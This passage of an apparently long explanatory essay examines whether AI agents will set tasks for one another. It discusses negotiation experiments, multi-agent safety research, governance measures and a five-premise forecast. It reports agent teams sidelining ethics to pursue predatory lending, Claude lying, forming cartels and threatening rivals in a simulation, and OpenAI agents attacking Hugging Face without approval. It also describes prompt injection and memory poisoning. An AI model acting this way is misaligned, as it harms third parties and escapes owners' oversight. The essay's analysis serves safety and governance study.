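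Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals were not carried out. In two of these, each participant had an even chance of getting the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a sizeable difference when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 for the same bike from the same buyer.

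The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly balanced, compared with 4.05 from those with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic adjusted for sellers who had asked for more to begin with.

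The participants were colleagues trading household items, with little reason to exploit one another. Companies would have more to gain from a stronger agent. If an agent can pay others to do tasks it has invented, a weaker agent may regularly accept too little for the work, and its owner will have no obvious reason to complain.

### Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved population?

Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that making each agent safe is not enough. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. If nothing punishes the ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. Agents mostly lack the norms, reputations and laws that restrain people.

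The argument is that any shared environment will contain some badly behaved agents, which may outcompete the rest, and that even a group of only well-behaved agents can behave badly. The fishing boats illustrate only the first claim, because ten of the captains were willing to ignore the warning.

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) compares single agents with teams of agents on the same 12 business tasks. On every task, the teams scored higher for business results and lower for ethics. In one task, the goal was to make a bank's lending more profitable. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers because this would be predatory, and it scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business. A team of agents using the same model planned to look for customers in low-income areas and keep refinancing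 their loans. It scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business.

The teams often divided the work so that no agent was responsible for the ethical goal. When an agent raised concerns, others ignored its emails or left it out of later conversations. These agents shared a goal, so this was not a conflict between owners. Ariel Flint, who led a study of bias in groups of agents at City St George's, University of London, warns that some risks may appear only in groups of a particular size.

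Several results support the case for training individual agents better. The ethical gap between single agents and teams was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety when acting as an agent. Mythos 5 reached far more truces than the older models. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a simulated contest between vending businesses in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

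These results weaken Bariach and Law's second claim, since they show that changes to one model's training can remove some group failures. They don't refute Bariach and Law, who accept that safer agents are likely to make a population safer. The results hardly affect the first claim, because all three agents in the migration test ran on the same model. Any improvement therefore reached every side of the dispute, whereas a company in an open market can improve only its own agent.

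Training can also make groups of agents behave worse. An agent that learns to resist exploitation may start forming cartels, while one that learns to cooperate may join the wrong project. When OpenAI's agents worked together without approval in July 2026, some attacked another company, Hugging Face, and reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from other agents played an important role. The same training would make an agent more willing to solve tasks that no person had set. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for those tests and used models with weaker safeguards, so the case is weaker evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

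### What rules and institutions could do

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that agents on the open internet don't form a society, because they have no common rules and no way to settle disputes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly sorts groups of agents by how much governance they share. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may sign a common agreement, or there may be no agreement. In the migration test, a single owner could have withdrawn two of the three instructions. Remedies are harder to apply when the agents have different owners, and hardest when those owners have no agreement.

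A verified identity connects an agent to the person or company behind it. Reputation depends on this, because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. But an agent can build up trust in small deals and then cheat in a large one. Reputation would also do little to stop sellers from colluding to keep prices high, because they still deliver what their customers order.

Arbitration can help when both sides have a reasonable case. In one of the Gradient Institute's examples, a buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. An agreement can settle such disputes by defining the terms, naming an arbitrator and allowing time to cancel. But arbitrators work at human speed, and the agents may have made hundreds more deals before a ruling. Baronchelli (2026), in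 *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that a few platforms will control their own agents tightly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms.

Spending limits are simpler, but an agent has to check them at the right moment. The Gradient Institute describes a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000. Its owner corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and agrees to a price above that. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this. Spending limits also don't protect other people's interests. The maintenance agent's repair cost almost nothing and still produced wrong invoices at another company.

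When agents set tasks for one another, it can become unclear who originated a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends labelling every instruction with its origin and keeping the label attached as the instruction passes between agents. Each company would also sign a log of its own agents' actions, in a form that others could not secretly alter. The signature would stop the company from later changing its account, though it would not prove that the account was true. The testing company could then learn that its agent was working on 29 February because another company's agent, acting under an engineer's standing instruction, had found a crash. These records help people trace harm after it happens, and could prevent some harm if agents refused requests with no identifiable owner.

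Barriers between the human economy and what Tomašev and colleagues call a sandbox economy of agents can contain harms that nobody has foreseen. The town's stagnant wages harmed no real workers, and *Project Deal*'s budgets kept its mistakes small. A partial barrier could let agents search and negotiate freely but delay purchases so that owners can cancel them. A marketplace could also automatically suspend agents whose prices rise together. But prices also rise together when every seller's costs go up, so this rule would sometimes punish honest sellers.

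Identity and records of origin seem the most useful first step, because arbitration and reputation both depend on knowing whose agent did what. None of these measures ensures that the agents' work is worth doing. As *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out, institutions that help a group perform better don't necessarily direct it towards good purposes. For example, the Mythos 5 tournament was effective at ending a dispute and cartels are effective at helping sellers cooperate, but being effective doesn't make an institution's purpose good.

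### Who answers for a task that no person set?

An agent cannot usefully be held responsible for a task, because it has no money or career to lose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that every agent have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on what it may do. This covers tasks that agents set for one another, because the party is responsible for the agent regardless of who wrote the instruction. If one company's maintenance agent asked another company's testing agent to run tests, the first company would answer for the request, and the second for its agent's decision to accept and for how it did the work. Neither could excuse itself by showing that no employee had asked for the tests.

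The recommendation is not legally binding, but companies that share a marketplace can write it into their contracts and agree in advance who pays for which kinds of damage. For other cases, Anthropic concluded after *Project Deal* that the legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

Responsibility is also hard to divide when the harm comes from several agents' reactions to one another. Each of the two shops can truthfully say that its agent only responded to public prices. The Gradient Institute suggests that a marketplace require owners to report any collusion they find in their agents' reasoning and to withdraw those agents. But an owner who profits from the high prices has little incentive to look for collusion.

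The customer who received the wrong invoice would have the clearest claim, against the company that sent it. That company could trace the error to the date library, but it probably has no contract with the library's owner, and open-source licences usually disclaim liability. It might have to bear the cost of a repair it never requested, which one agent designed and another tested overnight.

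## The argument that this will happen soon, premise by premise

Disputes over repairs like that one would be rare if agents seldom set tasks for one another. Several well-informed people expect the practice to become common, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

Jack Clark, in *Into the mist*, a newsletter issue from February 2026, called Moltbook a "wright brothers demo", meaning a crude first version of something important. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked what would happen when:

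- agents have a currency for trading with one another
- people can post paid tasks for agents on a site like Moltbook
- agents post paid tasks for people
- somebody picks out the posts that solved real problems and trains new models on the site
- agents use the site as a shared scratchpad, to influence newcomers or coordinate on a large scale
- models that anyone can download become good enough to run such agents, so that no company can control them by restricting access.

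Clark expected all of this to happen "unusually quickly" but gave no dates.

In the August 2026 study that included the fantasy games, Anthropic considers it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well. It also expects some institutions to become agent-only, because agents will be faster or cheaper than people. Many of these interactions would not involve one agent setting a task for another. For example, an agent might only check another's price.

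The most detailed argument is *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI. As tasks get longer, dividing them among several agents saves more time and often gives better results. Anthropic's research tool, in which a lead agent divides a question among helper agents, did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's own test, although it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Engineers had written the number of helpers and their roles into the tool's prompts by hand. Epoch AI expected developers to train models to make these decisions themselves, and thought major announcements were likely within a year or two.

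That forecast has held up well. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, describes a lead agent that can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. But Epoch AI wrote mostly about agents that share a developer or user, and considered the future of agents with competing interests much more uncertain.

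### Five premises

None of these sources sets out the whole argument, but together they suggest one with five premises:

1. Agents can finish substantial work unaided.
2. They can propose tasks worth doing.
3. They can reach and pay one another.
4. Their owners gain by leaving them running.
5. Human attention is the scarce input, so owners remove it.

If all five premises are true of the same agents, those agents can set one another tasks, and their owners have a reason to let them. The argument is weaker if different premises are true of different agents. For example, a model that can finish a freelance project may not have permission to hire anyone.

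### Can agents finish the work?

The best evidence is the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 verified freelancers. People compare each agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

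The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. On 240 projects, successes rose from 6 to about 99. Some of the improvement came from better harnesses. The latest jump is specific to one model, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

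The completion rate strongly affects whether chains of tasks continue. In the earlier example, each completed task led to four proposals, and other agents accepted 40% of them. If agents completed 2.5% of the tasks they accepted, the follow-up rate would be 4 × 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.04. With a completion rate of 41.3%, it would be 0.66, and with 62.5%, it would reach the threshold of 1. These figures only illustrate the effect, because most requests between agents would be much smaller than a freelance project.

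Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, object that the projects in tests like this are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. A freelancer also has to find clients, discover what they really want and adapt when they change their minds. In the index, a person has already turned a need into a clear project, whereas agents that set one another tasks would have to do that themselves.

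*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote from a machine-learning conference in July, raises another objection, about reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, so its owner could safely give it only those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which would make it hard to use without supervision. Most tests don't distinguish these cases. When the speaker's team measured accuracy and reliability separately, they found that accuracy had risen dramatically over about two years, but reliability by only five or ten percentage points.

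The team's measurements predate Fable 5.2, so the gap may have narrowed. But unpredictable failures matter more in a chain of agents than in a single job, because the next agent may start work on a bad result before anyone has looked at it.

### Can they propose tasks worth doing?

Models can already write useful practice tasks. In one environment, Explorer-Zero's tasks trained an agent almost as well as human-written ones. Some commercial agents also propose real work. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the company's personal agent "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". But those goals belong to the user, who can ignore a bad suggestion.

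Agents choose less well when they have no such goal to follow. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to write short fiction on any subject and criticise one another's work. Several agents in separate runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". A sensible proposal can be worthless if hundreds of other agents have just made it. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models.

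Agents also need to know whether a task was done well before they can decide what should follow. According to the keynote, AI is still much better at tasks that can be verified. A program can confirm that a date library no longer crashes, but if the maintenance agent asked another agent to make the library's manual friendlier, no program could reliably check the result. A model could judge the new manual, but it might share the writer's taste. Even the Remote Labor Index depends on human judges.

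The same keynote speaker doubted that language models were anywhere near making the great creative leaps of human science. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about two months later, which is strong evidence against that doubt, at least in mathematics. This result is only weak evidence about the manual, because a computer could check the proof.

### Can they reach and pay one another?

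The technology exists. A2A lets agents find one another and x402 lets them pay, so they already have the currency that Clark asked about.

People also trust agents with substantial purchases. Demand for Muse was so high that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Ukrainian report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the active users who shopped through Muse spent an average of over $200 per purchase.

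However, these are mostly sales to people. If Muse buys a pair of shoes, the chain usually ends when the shoes arrive. Hodge estimates that AI agents accounted for at most about $1.9 million of payments on three blockchains. Two of Clark's questions also directly involve a person, either as the customer who posts a task or the worker who does it.

Security may limit trade between agents more than payment does. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads material from untrusted sources, and can send information out. Anyone can then trick the agent into leaking the data by hiding an instruction in a message. An agent that accepts tasks from strangers has to read untrusted material, and it often needs private data and outside contact to do useful work.

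Lasting memory makes this worse, because an attacker could plant harmless-looking fragments in an agent's memory that the agent would later assemble into a harmful instruction, researchers at Palo Alto Networks warn. A2A's signed cards can prove who sent a request, but not that it is safe to carry out. A cautious owner might therefore let an agent work only with a short list of known partners, which would still allow plenty of trade, but much less than an open market.

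### Do owners gain by leaving them running?

Companies are investing heavily in the expectation that they do. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October 2026, about six weeks after Meta's announcement. About a quarter of the people who set up Muse use it every day, according to Сизов.

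OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, are always on, and each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without being asked, if the user has given them access to the accounts they need. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Dots on 2 December from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, and made them available in much of Europe.

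These agents keep running and can act first, which are two conditions for setting tasks without human direction. But their popular uses are errands for their owners, such as sorting email, managing a calendar and shopping. The sign-ups are good evidence that people want an agent on call, but they don't show that people would benefit if it also found work for other agents.

Somebody also has to pay for the computing. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*, reports that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the cost of the company's Grok Bot "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue, although the bot had 800,000 paid weekly users. TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became ‘unsustainably high’* covers the limits that followed. Forlini (2026), in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*, raised the possibility that computing costs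 would end personal agents altogether.

Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. By a rough calculation, a $20 monthly subscription would buy 500,000 tokens, or about 17,000 a day, even if input were free. Anthropic's 45 agents used about 100,000 tokens for each software flaw they found, so finding one flaw would use up about six days of the subscription. OpenAI pays its own costs, not Anthropic's list price, and can use cheaper models, but an agent that worked hard all day would still cost far more than its owner pays.

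Under a flat fee, the user also benefits from extra work that the provider pays for. Leaving an agent to look for more work overnight costs the user nothing extra, so the provider has to impose a limit. If users paid for each task, they would have a reason to stop the agent themselves. Meta plans to keep Muse free for most users and take a share of their purchases, so it has a reason to pay for activity that ends in a sale, but not for two agents to improve each other's documentation.

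Costs are falling quickly, which weakens this objection. In early November, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business said that bringing Dots to many more people would require a breakthrough in efficiency. A month later, OpenAI said it had achieved one. Its GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, according to Forlini. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient, and expects it to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

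### Will owners remove human attention?

Suppose a company's agents ask for approval 300 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds to read. Someone would spend 100 minutes a day reading them, probably less carefully towards the end. As agents get faster and cheaper, the person accounts for a larger share of the time and cost, and a competitor that removes the person can move faster.

This may already be happening in AI research. Clark summarises a July 2025 workshop report, which predicted that human oversight of research would probably decline as AI did more of the work. Faster progress would also make it harder for people to notice problems and intervene.

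But people may save a scarce input for the work where it matters most instead of removing it. Clark mentions this possibility as "o-ring automation", in which people concentrate on the steps that remain hard for AI. AI as Normal Technology divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something that people can answer for. Writing code was only about a third of the work, so even instant coding would save at most that third. By this account, deciding and delivering are not shrinking and may be growing.

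If that is right, choosing the task is the step most likely to stay with humans, and the argument needs agents to take over that step. But the claim is about most companies today, and some owners could still delegate the choice, as the maintenance agent's owner did just by telling it to keep the library reliable.

Owners can also choose to keep approvals. With the office agents covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, a company can require permission for sensitive actions such as sending an email, and can pause an agent if something goes wrong. Liability gives companies a reason to use such controls, because an agent that deletes a customer's data can cost a company far more than it saved by skipping approvals. A law could require a person's consent before an agent hires another company's agent or spends above a certain amount.

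The effect would depend on what needs approval. If a person had to approve every request, chains of tasks would move at human speed, but agents could set one another thousands of tasks if the person only had to approve a monthly budget.

### Demand comes from people

An agent doesn't need tested software or a cheaper insurance policy itself, so someone else has to want the result. Suppose two agents start with $100 each and repeatedly hire each other, and every task uses $1 of computing from an outside supplier. What they pay each other stays between them, but after 200 tasks the supplier has all the money. To continue, they need a customer, an investor or an owner willing to cover the loss.

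Tasks can depend on human demand without each having its own human customer. Companies buy a great deal from other companies, and a shopper who buys a loaf of bread helps pay the firm that serviced the baker's oven without ever having heard of it. Similarly, one person who wants reliable software could pay for a long chain of tasks between agents. Agent-to-agent work could grow enormously while all of it still depended, indirectly, on what people were willing to buy.

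Demand therefore limits how much the whole system can spend, but not how many of the tasks are set by agents. It also doesn't rule out useless work, since a trader may fund agents in the hope of a profit that never comes.

### Was Moltbook a preview?

There are other reasons besides the Tsinghua study's timing analysis to doubt that Moltbook's agents were directing themselves. Anyone can type the site's posting commands by hand, according to *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit. Owners can also edit their agents' instructions to make them funnier or more likely to attract attention. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) noted that some people appeared to be posing as AI.

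Platformer found that many of the most popular X posts about Moltbook were fake, including one that appeared to show an agent publishing its owner's credit card details. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy praised the site while quoting screenshots that turned out to be fake.

beSpacific's *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* cites an analysis by Jing Wang that describes the site as largely people operating on a huge scale through AI. Wang found that the agents' behaviour came mainly from their initial prompts and underlying models.

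*Moltbook & Others* (Creators AI, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, was also sceptical and considered the site an interesting social experiment and nothing more. The newsletter paraphrases Chan and does not quote him, so the "nothing more" may be its own emphasis.

Some evidence supports the other side. The writer Scott Alexander connected his own agent to Moltbook and found that its posts were much like the others. Platformer concluded that agents had probably written much of the site, although it was often impossible to be sure about a particular post.

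A machine can write a post that was a person's idea, so both accounts may be largely right. The doubts mean Moltbook can't serve as a demonstration, but they don't count against any of the five premises, because the evidence for those, such as the Remote Labor Index scores, doesn't depend on Moltbook.

### How quickly do people adapt?

Even if agents can do all this, organisations may take a long time to use them. The "AI as normal technology" view, named after an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the industrial revolution. It accepts that AI will transform society but expects this to take decades. AI as Normal Technology describes four stages:

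1. Researchers improve what models can do.
2. Companies turn those abilities into products.
3. Early users learn how to work with the products.
4. Organisations rearrange themselves around the technology.

The last stage is the slowest. When factories first got electricity, their owners tried to replace the steam engine with an electric generator and leave everything else as it was, which didn't work well. It took about 40 years to develop the better approach of putting power wherever it was needed and rearranging the factory around the assembly line. That also meant changes to training, hiring and labour law. The keynote puts AI at the very beginning of this stage, even in software engineering.

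Muse's growth doesn't refute this view, because installing an app belongs to an earlier stage. A company that let its agents take work from other companies' agents would have to change its contracts, budgets, security and insurance, and its partners would have to do the same. The view is less persuasive about work inside a single company that already runs on software, where one engineer can immediately allow an agent to start a hundred helpers without reorganizing the company.

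The keynote also makes an exception for a sudden break with past trends, such as AI that greatly speeds up its own development. It argues that even this would not remove outside limits such as the years needed for clinical trials.

### Three forecasts

"AI systems will soon set tasks for one another" can refer to tasks in training, to subtasks under a human goal, or to populations of agents that sustain themselves with no human goal. Each forecast needs a different version of the premises:

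| Premise | Tasks in training | Subtasks under a human goal | Self-sustaining populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can finish the work | Only some of the time | Usually | Often enough to keep chains going |
| They can propose worthwhile tasks | Worth practising | Useful for the stated goal | Worth somebody's money |
| They can reach and pay one another | Not needed | Contact needed, payment only between owners | Both needed |
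| Owners gain by leaving them running | Developer gets a better model | User gets a result | Unclear |
| Owners remove human attention | From writing problems | From dividing up the work | From every stage |

The argument needs the fewest assumptions when AI systems set tasks for training. The system solving the tasks is meant to fail often, and nobody has to want its answers. A single developer can run the whole process, so the objections about payment, dealing with strangers and slow adoption hardly apply. Absolute Zero and Explorer-Zero already train systems this way, although weak checks are still a problem.

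Agents also already set subtasks under a human goal, as the Navier–Stokes swarm and Fable 5.2's subagents show. Epoch AI's argument supports the forecast for this kind of task-setting. The person who sets the goal provides the demand and can judge the final result, so the agents need good judgment only about the steps in between. Agents with the same owner can contact each other easily, but the objections about payment, security and approval apply again when the owners differ.

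A self-sustaining population requires all five premises to be true, a follow-up rate that stays at 1 or above, and enough income to cover its computing. The premise about owners is also hard to reconcile with the absence of a human goal. Owners have no reason to pay for agents that bring them no gain, and if they leave agents running because they profit from it, the agents are serving a human goal, even if it is as vague as "make money".

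Downloadable models, which Clark asks about, may offer a way around this. Nobody could switch off agents running on these models by closing an account with an AI company, and Clark expects such agents to spread wherever computing power is available. They would still need to obtain that computing power. They could earn it by selling things people want, which would make them depend on human demand again, or they could use other people's computers without the owners' knowledge.
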